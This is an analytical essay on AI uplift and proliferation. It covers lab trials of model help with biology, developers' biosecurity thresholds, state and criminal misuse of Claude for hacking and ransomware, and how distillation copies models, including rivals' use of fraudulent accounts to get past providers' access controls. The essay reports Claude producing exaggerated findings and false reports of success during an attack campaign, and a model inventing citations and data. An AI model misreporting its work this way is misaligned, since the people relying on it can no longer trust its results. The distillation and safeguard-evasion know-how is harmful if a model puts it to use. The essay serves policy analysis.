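After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest gain is most likely, but no gain or even a small loss is quite possible. A gain much above two and a half times is unlikely.

As with the hypothetical ten-step project, gains on separate tasks do not simply multiply. The same statistical model estimates that access makes finishing all three central tasks 1.32 times as likely, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, whereas multiplying a gain of 1.42 for each task would make it nearly three times as likely.

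Participants with models got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached each step except the last step of assembling DNA. For that step, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, and a novice has little chance of catching such errors. People who used models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

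Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This fits the older research on tacit knowledge, since a video can show how an experienced person holds a flask and what healthy cells look like. The models could comment on photographs, but 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants with models considered them less useful in the eighth week than in the second, while those without had become more confident that a model would have helped.

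More than half of the novices in the internet group succeeded at the cell task with no mentor and no AI. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge a cell's health from a mentor. The skill may never have been as tacit as people thought, or online video may have already made much of it public, and either way a model had less to add.

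The trial was easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a covert group would have to find, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But participants could study only during sessions, and a determined person would have more than eight weeks. The models tested are also now more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed how much the models helped with growing cells, but nearly all of their participants were beginners.

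The UK AI Security Institute is more confident that models help with laboratory work. It says that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for these findings and no success rate for people without a model, so readers can't calculate the uplift. The link with heavier use is also hard to interpret, because people whose experiments are going well have more reason to keep asking questions than people who have given up. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

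The institute's tests of the models themselves give a reason to expect better results from newer ones. By late 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on written questions about failed experiments. That year they also first overtook experts on questions that included photographs of the kind a struggling novice might take. Later models may have helped the participants in Boston more if poor advice held them back, but better scores would make less difference if the participants lacked manual skill or didn't know what to ask.

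On present evidence, models greatly improve novices' written answers in biology and probably improve their laboratory work somewhat. The evidence on laboratory work comes mainly from a single trial with old models.

### What developers say about newer models

No public trial of that kind has tested the models of 2026, so the main evidence about them comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds. A model meets the "CB-1" threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It meets the "CB-2" threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

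In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, mainly as a precaution. The company says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has such capabilities, and that it would have needed compelling evidence to classify this one lower. The decision therefore does not contradict the laboratory trial, which tested weaker models on a narrower question.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The company thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. It released the model to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers that pass requests about advanced biology to an older model, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

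The strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled with language models. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists and three were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had produced better strategies than all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

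Anthropic suggests that access to Mythos 5 "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", which may be true, but six teams are too few to establish it. If luck alone decided the ranking, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. All six teams had the model, so the exercise does not show how the specialists or the generalists would have done without it. The estimate of 40 to 95 days is only the graders' opinion.

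The company's uplift trials were about as small. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that those with the model did significantly better, but with only three people in the comparison group, one unusually able or careless chemist could change the result. In a biological trial, five teams of three wrote scenarios with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

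The testers' complaints are in some ways more informative than the scores. Mythos 5 made arithmetical mistakes, invented citations and data, and gave different estimates of the same quantity when asked again. Made-up figures were worded as confidently as looked-up ones, so users could tell them apart only by working them out again. In chemistry, users with more expertise got more out of the model. This suggests that a novice would get much less from Mythos 5 than its test scores imply, for much the same reason that the participants in Boston ordered the wrong materials. It also suggests that people who were already fairly capable may gain the most, which is what worries Anthropic about well-resourced groups.

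Anthropic has kept the same classification for later models. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September, it held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

Very few people could check any of these judgements. Anthropic ran most of its tests itself, and one of its own officers makes the final decision. Anthropic also engaged the outsiders who took part. The consultancy Deloitte provided a panel of experts to probe Mythos 5, other outside experts graded the trials, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped to build some of the automated tests. The public sees only a summary of what they found. An independent researcher with an ordinary account could not repeat the biology tests on Fable 5, because the safeguards would send the questions to the older model. The researcher would need Anthropic's permission to use a version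 without the safeguards.

MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the Mythos 5.1 decision and noted how much it depends on human-intensive evaluations. These tests are probably the most realistic available, but they are slow and expensive to repeat, and their participants may not be typical. Automated tests like the Virology Capabilities Test are easier to rerun but show less about what a person could do with the answers.

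The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is in a better position to judge than most outsiders because it has tested more than 30 frontier systems and does not sell any. But it withholds the details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse, so the public has to take its word too. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since a full account of what a model did well would help someone planning harm.

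Anthropic has commercial reasons both to understate and to overstate how dangerous its models are. A higher classification obliges it to restrict a product, but a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises the model's power. Its specific results probably deserve more weight than its overall verdicts, as do results that other people have reproduced. Several developers and research groups report Virology Capabilities Test scores for their own or each other's models, but nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the crop exercise.

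### Skill and labour in cyber attacks

A cyber attack takes place on computers and requires no lab work, such as keeping a cell culture alive, so a model that writes working code has already done part of the job. Some of the best-known public evidence comes from real misuse rather than trials, and Anthropic is again the source.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude's output sometimes included exaggerated findings and false reports of success, so the operators still had to check it.

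This looks much more like rented labour than a transfer of know-how. The group had chosen its targets and built a system to direct Claude, which suggests that its members already knew how to carry out such attacks. They gained the work of many more people, at a speed that people could not match. They presumably still had their system after Anthropic closed the accounts, and a state agency may also have had other staff. Such a group gains mostly by running more attacks at once, which a test of whether novices can answer harder questions would not measure.

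Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal based in Britain who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200 a package. According to Anthropic, the seller seemed unable to write or fix the hardest parts without Claude and depended on it to make a working product.

Anthropic had to infer the seller's lack of skill from how they used Claude. A competent programmer who wanted to save time might make many of the same requests, and outsiders have not seen the conversations. But if Anthropic read them correctly, Claude supplied an ability the seller lacked, which makes this a clearer case of uplift than the spying campaign.

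There is no sign that the seller learned to write the software unaided. The seller relied on Claude's skill to make a finished product, and closing the account could not recover the copies already sold. The buyers needed even less skill than the seller and may never have used an AI model.

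## How can a model's answers make another model more capable?

A model's answers can make another model more capable even if nobody reads them. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Some of the teacher's ability ends up in the student's weights, and anyone who has those weights can use it without querying the teacher.

Developers first distilled their own models, to make them cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to move the ability of a large neural network into a small one that could serve many users. Their method relies on the way a network gives its answers. A network that labels photographs works out a raw score for every possible label and then turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score for label i, its probability is

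qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. It is normally 1, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together.

A model's probabilities for the wrong labels are useful for training another model. Hinton and colleagues point out that a network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. If the raw scores for a photograph of a car are 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot", the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5, they are about 70%, 21% and 9%. A student that gets these probabilities, rather than just the label "car", also learns from the photograph that cars look more like garbage trucks than like carrots. The higher temperature makes that difference large enough to affect the student's training.

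During training, the student works out its own probabilities, p, for the same photograph at the same temperature. The training program then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

where the sum runs over all the labels. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and also to match a large network's probabilities for each picture. It made 74 errors on the test pictures, compared with 146 after ordinary training alone and 67 for the large network. In another run, they removed every 3 from the small network's training pictures. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to pictures of other digits.

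### When only the text is visible

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one token. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can read all these probabilities and apply the loss above at every token. An outsider usually gets only the tokens the model picked. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues note in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that commercial programming interfaces hide the probabilities.

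The outsider can still treat the teacher's text as the right answer. If the teacher's reply to a prompt consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training program reduces

loss = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | prompt, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student would have written exactly the teacher's words. A token that the student gave a 1% chance adds 4.6 to the loss, while one it gave a 90% chance adds only 0.1.

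The student learns less from each answer when it sees only the teacher's text and not the probabilities behind it. Suppose the teacher is advising a baker and has written "let the dough stand". It gives "longer" a 70% chance of coming next, "overnight" 20% and "somewhere" 10%. With the full probabilities, the student can learn all three figures at once. From a single reply it gets one word, most likely "longer", and its loss on that word reaches zero only when it predicts the word with complete certainty. The reply doesn't show that "overnight" would also have been reasonable, or how confident the teacher was.

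The owner of the teacher model can read its probabilities directly, but an outsider can recover much of that information by asking the same question many times. If the teacher picks tokens according to its probabilities, about 700 replies in a thousand will continue with "longer" and about 200 with "overnight". Averaged over enough replies, the loss computed from text alone approaches the loss computed from the full probabilities.

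In practice, a student model can often learn enough from one answer to each prompt. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) developed the text-only method for machine translation, where a sentence has many acceptable translations. The teacher assigned the single translation used for each sentence an average of only 1.3% of its total probability in German and 2.3% in Thai. Students trained on these translations still did better in German than students trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, and about as well in Thai. Hiding the probabilities therefore doesn't prevent copying, though it makes it less efficient.

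### From a list of questions to a trained student

Distillation from text starts with a list of prompts, and the topics they cover largely determine what the student model can learn. A developer can take prompts from existing exams and websites or have a model write them. Sometimes the answers are already public, so the developer doesn't have to query the model for them. Gudibande and colleagues, for example, built a large training set from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

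Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a well-documented example of the whole process in *s1*. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, from 16 sources. They then had Google's Gemini answer each one and kept both its written reasoning and its final answer.

They then dropped failed queries and badly formatted questions, along with any question that either of two smaller models could already solve, since the student would have little to learn from it. From the remaining 24,496, they chose a final set of 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with longer reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the two models' attempts and sorted the questions by subject.

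The last stage is fine-tuning, which is further training for a model that has already learned from a very large amount of text. The student was a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

A student model that trains only on a teacher model's finished answers never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because those answers don't contain them. A developer can avoid this by having the student attempt problems and a teacher grade the attempts.

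The Chinese company DeepSeek used a model's judgments to train its reasoning model R1, as it explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It had an earlier DeepSeek model compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order. It then trained a separate grading model on 66,000 of the clearer comparisons and used that model's scores to reward better answers. DeepSeek used these scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that a model can learn to score well without giving better answers. DeepSeek used its own model as the judge, but judgments are text, so in principle an outsider could get them from someone else's model.

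### Why the working is worth more than the answer

Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A student model that trains on a question and only its final answer gets at most a few tokens to learn from, and can reduce its loss by memorising them. A written solution may run to thousands of tokens and can include examples of splitting up the problem, checking a step and abandoning a failed approach. On competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning, whereas GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, averaged 711 tokens in its entire response.

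The reasoning in an answer seems to matter more than whether the final result is correct. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 training set correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) also found that a model can improve by training on another model's solutions. A small mathematics model scored 62.6% on a test, and training it on its own correct solutions raised this to only 63.4%. The researchers then trained the original model on solutions from a copy that had been through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets a reward for each correct answer. This raised the original model's score to 74.2%, almost level with the copy's 74.8%. Both sets of solutions ended in correct answers, so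 the gain must have come from how the copy's solutions were written.

But a student model can also learn to imitate the look of careful reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, a 2026 audit of distillation on medical exam questions, reports that distillation raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 81.8% to 84.2% while the share of faulty reasoning steps rose from 22.8% to 30.6%. Such a model might be good enough for sitting exams but a poor source of know-how for a novice who has to follow the steps.

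### What small sets of answers have achieved

In March 2023, a Stanford group showed that copying could be cheap (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). They started with 175 examples written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more instructions and answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on these took three hours and cost less than $100. In blind comparisons between the resulting model, Alpaca, and text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

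Five of the project's student authors did the judging, mostly on everyday tasks such as writing emails, so the tie is weaker evidence of equal ability than it seems. Alpaca also produced false information more often than the model whose answers it was trained on. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city stopped being the capital in 1974.

Gudibande and colleagues tested whether such students matched ChatGPT's abilities or only sounded like it. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

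The student models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged 98% of that student's answers authoritative in tone, compared with 57% for the original LLaMA. A rater who did not know the subject could easily mistake this style for knowledge.

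Copying a narrower set of answers worked better. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-weight model scored 17 before distillation and 10 after training on the broad set of conversations. Training on about 6,000 questions and answers written to resemble the test raised its score to 22, and the same method raised a 13-billion-weight model's score from 20 to 27. ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrower training closed over a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger one.

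These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both the students and the teachers were weak by later standards. By 2025 developers could start from a much stronger student and collect long written reasoning instead of chat. The results on the 2024 AIME were very different:

| Further training of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model | Teacher's answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.7% |
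| Reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*) | None | 47.0% |
| Distillation from Gemini (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Distillation from R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 800,000 | 72.6% |

The exam has only 30 problems, and training on the thousand examples raised the student's score from 8 correct answers to 15. Forcing the student to keep reasoning when it tried to stop early raised its score to 17, one short of what Muennighoff and colleagues measured for its teacher. The gain was smaller on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 49.0% to 56.6%. The models in the table did not all start from exactly the same version of Qwen, so small differences between their scores mean little.

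Choosing the examples carefully made a large difference. Models trained on 1,000 examples that Muennighoff and colleagues picked at random, only for long reasoning, or only for variety did around 30% worse on the AIME on average, while training on all 59,000 added little. A better teacher also helped. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version of s1 used R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's, and Muennighoff and colleagues describe that version as stronger.

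DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, rather than an outside company's. But it used only R1's written samples and ordinary fine-tuning, which an outsider with enough of the same text could also do. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on the AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o. The comparison with reinforcement learning probably matters most for proliferation. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-weight model still scored 25.6 points lower on the AIME than the version trained on R1's answers.

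### Adding ability or bringing it out

A thousand worked examples cannot contain much mathematics, so many researchers think a small set mainly trains a student model to use abilities it already has. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws this conclusion from the s1 result and describes the ability to reason as "latent in pretrained weights". Gudibande and colleagues had reached a similar view from their failures, and argued that a model gets most of its ability from its original training and that building a better base model helps far more than collecting more answers to imitate.

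If they are right, distillation should do little for a student with nothing left to bring out. Sometimes it does harm. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes that earlier studies compared distilled students with each other but not with the same models before distillation. It made that comparison for Qwen models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights on five sets of mathematics problems. In most set-ups, the students did worse after training on a teacher's reasoning than before.

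Researchers who think distillation adds ability rely on a different measurement. Kim and colleagues distinguish accuracy, the chance that a single attempt is right, from capability, which is whether at least one of many attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 60% greatly improves its accuracy on that problem, but its capability was already high.

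On this measure, DeepSeek's distillation did add capability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared the 7-billion-weight student with the model it started from. The student solved more problems when both had the same number of attempts, at every number up to 256, which the paper attributes to new patterns of reasoning learned from R1. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, did not take the original model beyond what it could already do.

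Kim and colleagues found the same gain but attributed it to new knowledge. They trained their own student only on problems the original model could already solve some of the time. Its accuracy rose but its capability did not, and it got worse at the hardest problems. However, DeepSeek's student had reportedly trained on 800,000 answers, far more than theirs, so the amount of training may also explain the result.

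An October 2026 experiment by Tang and Yang, reported in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separates skill from knowledge more cleanly. It used invented facts that no model could have seen before or worked out by reasoning. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits. A student model learned 20 tables and how to apply them in sequence. One teacher model knew those tables and five more. Another knew no additional tables but could solve branching problems, which require solving two parts separately, remembering both results and then combining them.

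In this experiment, the student wrote its own attempts and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every token. Students picked up the skill easily but learned few of the facts. Averaged over four models, they solved 79.1% of branching problems of kinds they had never practised, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had nothing new to teach. They answered 13.1% of single questions about the new tables and 0.5% of problems that used the tables repeatedly. On real tasks, the same method raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

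This is almost the reverse of the TEA laser case, where builders could get the facts from papers but not the skill. The parallel is loose, because combining steps in the right order is a different skill from positioning a capacitor.

The failure to pass on facts also depends on the loss formula. Tang and Yang used a loss that weights each possible token by the probability the student gives it. Tokens the student would almost never write therefore count for almost nothing, so the teacher can do little to correct the facts the student is missing. When they weighted by the teacher's probabilities instead, much more factual knowledge passed to the student. Hinton's loss uses the teacher's probabilities, and so in effect does the text-only loss, because the student trains on the teacher's own words. An outsider who copies text should therefore be able to pass on facts if the answers contain them,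 as happened with the targeted questions about Wikipedia.

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found a similar imbalance at an earlier stage of training. Relying more on the teacher generally improved the student's reasoning, but beyond a certain point the student's recall of facts began to decline.

A small set of answers probably improves a student model mainly by teaching it to organise and apply what it already knows. Adding knowledge takes answers that cover that knowledge, and usually many more of them. A small set can still add to proliferation risk, because whoever runs the student cares whether it can now do the task, not whether the ability was latent before. Strong open-weight models also have much more latent ability to bring out than the model the Alpaca team started from in 2023.

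### What copying costs

Suppose a developer collects 16 million answers, about the scale of the copying that American companies have alleged. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, the total is 32 billion tokens. At $20 per million tokens, they would cost $640,000, or four cents an answer.

The answer length and price are assumptions, and the total cost rises in proportion to each. If every answer ran to 8,793 tokens, as R1's reasoning did on competition problems, the total would be about $2.8 million. It would also rise if the developer paid for several answers to each prompt or threw many away. Taori and colleagues, however, paid less than one cent for each of Alpaca's answers, which were short. At four cents each, the thousand answers behind s1 would cost $40 and a set of 800,000 would cost $32,000.

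These figures exclude the cost of the prompts, the staff, the computing power to train the student and a strong model to start from, though an open-weight model is free. The answers cost so little that money would rarely stop a company from collecting them, and a private individual could afford a small set.

If the provider closed the copier's accounts, the copier would still have the answers already collected and the student model trained on them. That model runs on computers the provider doesn't control, without the provider's filters or monitoring.

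Some of the teacher's caution may survive in the student. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models gave fewer toxic replies as they trained on more of ChatGPT's output, because they also copied its refusals of questionable requests. But anyone who holds a student's weights can alter them. Refusing dangerous questions also doesn't fully protect a provider. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training on harmless-looking answers can raise a student's harmful capabilities.

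## How much have rival developers gained from copied answers?

American AI companies can count the questions their models seem to have received from rivals, but they cannot see what the rivals did with the answers. The companies' allegations are therefore much more specific about how many answers Chinese developers collected than about how much those developers' models improved.

OpenAI made the first complaint, which was about DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025 and seemed to rival OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, at a small fraction of the cost. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

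In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI's more specific claims that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically for distillation. These claims describe how DeepSeek gained access, but not how many answers it took or which of its models trained on them.

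On the same day, Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models. Google blamed private companies and state-aligned actors, according to Fox News.

### Sixteen million exchanges, then forty-five

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, brings the two sets of figures together.

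| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the questions targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

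SCSP gives a total of at least 44.8 million, although the four rows add up to 45.35 million. The gap seems to come from rounding, since Anthropic's February total of "over 16 million" is about 16.55 million. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified any of these counts.

Anthropic has fairly specific evidence about who asked the questions. It says that data attached to the requests led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In some cases, other AI companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

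The prompts also suggest that the answers were for training. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce the kind of worked solution that teaches a student model most. Other prompts were for grading answers against a marking scheme, which would suit reinforcement learning. But a company may test the answers it collects, discard them or use them to train an experimental model it never releases, and Anthropic would see the same traffic in each case.

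U.S. officials soon repeated the accusation. In an April memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns." TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* (2026) reports that a State Department cable asking diplomats to raise the matter abroad named the same three companies that Anthropic had named in February.

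In July Kratsios went further and said that Moonshot had built its new model, Kimi K3, by distilling Anthropic's Fable. CyberScoop pointed out that he gave no details of how the government knew.

### The September advisory

The broadest accusation came in September 2026, when America's National Security Agency, its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development rather than a supplement to it.

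The agencies infer how much the companies depended on copied answers from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication, which is a weak argument. Answers cost little, so a company might collect a great many of them for a modest improvement. Anthropic also counted more than 80 times as many exchanges from MiniMax as from DeepSeek, yet the agencies describe distillation as the core of both companies' work. Anthropic's counts cover only one provider, and the agencies may have classified evidence about what happened inside the companies. But the published argument includes no evidence linking the number of answers the companies took to how much they depended on them.

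The dates are also a problem. The agencies write that DeepSeek took data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3, its general model, and R1, which it built on V3. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and the first R1 a month later. The twelve models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September.

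Later versions of R1 and V3 explain some of this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, covers the original R1, an update called R1-0528 and a newer V3.1. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's main body for testing AI models.) R1-0528 dates from late May, so it could have trained on answers from Claude 3.7, released in February. V3.1 came out only about two weeks after GPT-5, leaving very little time to collect answers and train on them. Neither version could have trained on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared the day before CAISI published its results, but one of the further versions of V3 that DeepSeek released that autumn and winter might have.

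No later version would make the date range correct, though, because outside customers could not yet query GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025. The agencies may have merged several campaigns from different times into one list. Such careless drafting would be no reason to think the copying never happened.

More importantly, the list gives no evidence that DeepSeek trained the original R1, the model that made it famous, on a reasoning model's answers. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" were available before R1 came out, and none of them reasons at length before answering. The obvious model to copy would have been o1, which is not listed. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, and that may be true, but the advisory does not support it.

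The list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. It is hard to see how training on its answers would involve unauthorised access.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of the copied data. At the four cents an answer assumed earlier, even ten million answers would have cost DeepSeek only $400,000. The omission is large only if "true cost" means what American companies spent building the models that produced the answers.

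The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Anthropic said in February that it had no evidence of direct government coordination. Both could be right, since the government could have known about the campaigns without organising them.

### Replies and counter-charges

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not reply to Fox News about Anthropic's report. Moonshot had not responded to the charge about Kimi K3 when *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable* (Park, 2026) appeared.

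China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and adds that distillation is common practice in both countries. American developers do routinely distil their own models, but that does not address the evidence about fraudulent accounts. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) interprets the American campaign as an effort to keep AI access and competition aligned with American interests.

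Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's work. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions pirated books and scraped web articles, and Just Security treats this as an objection that any serious case for sanctions must answer. SCSP replies that distillation itself isn't wrong, but deception and bypassing access controls are. That distinction is reasonable, but it may not satisfy writers whose pirated books were used for training.

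Copying also goes in the other direction. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American developer, started the fine-tuning of its Inkling model with text from Kimi K2.5, a model made by Moonshot in Beijing. This was lawful because Moonshot had released Kimi's weights openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to use their models' answers in this way. If Kimi K2.5 had itself learned from Claude, some of Claude's ability may have reached an American competitor through Moonshot, though nobody could tell how much.

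The question of hypocrisy affects how much sympathy the American companies deserve. It has no bearing on how much their rivals gained.

### Estimates of the gain

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate. It supports export controls on advanced chips, and some people take Chinese progress as proof that those controls have failed. Anthropic argues that this progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models.

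Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, tried to quantify the gain in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model and were probably a small team's experiment. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert says a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. He therefore accepts that this much text could meaningfully improve a model after its original training, but doubts it was a crucial factor.

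The total depends heavily on the assumed answer length. At the 2,000 tokens per answer used earlier to estimate the cost of copying, the same exchanges would total about 33 billion tokens. Agents produce much more text than that on long programming tasks, so Lambert's figure may well be closer, but Anthropic has not published the lengths.

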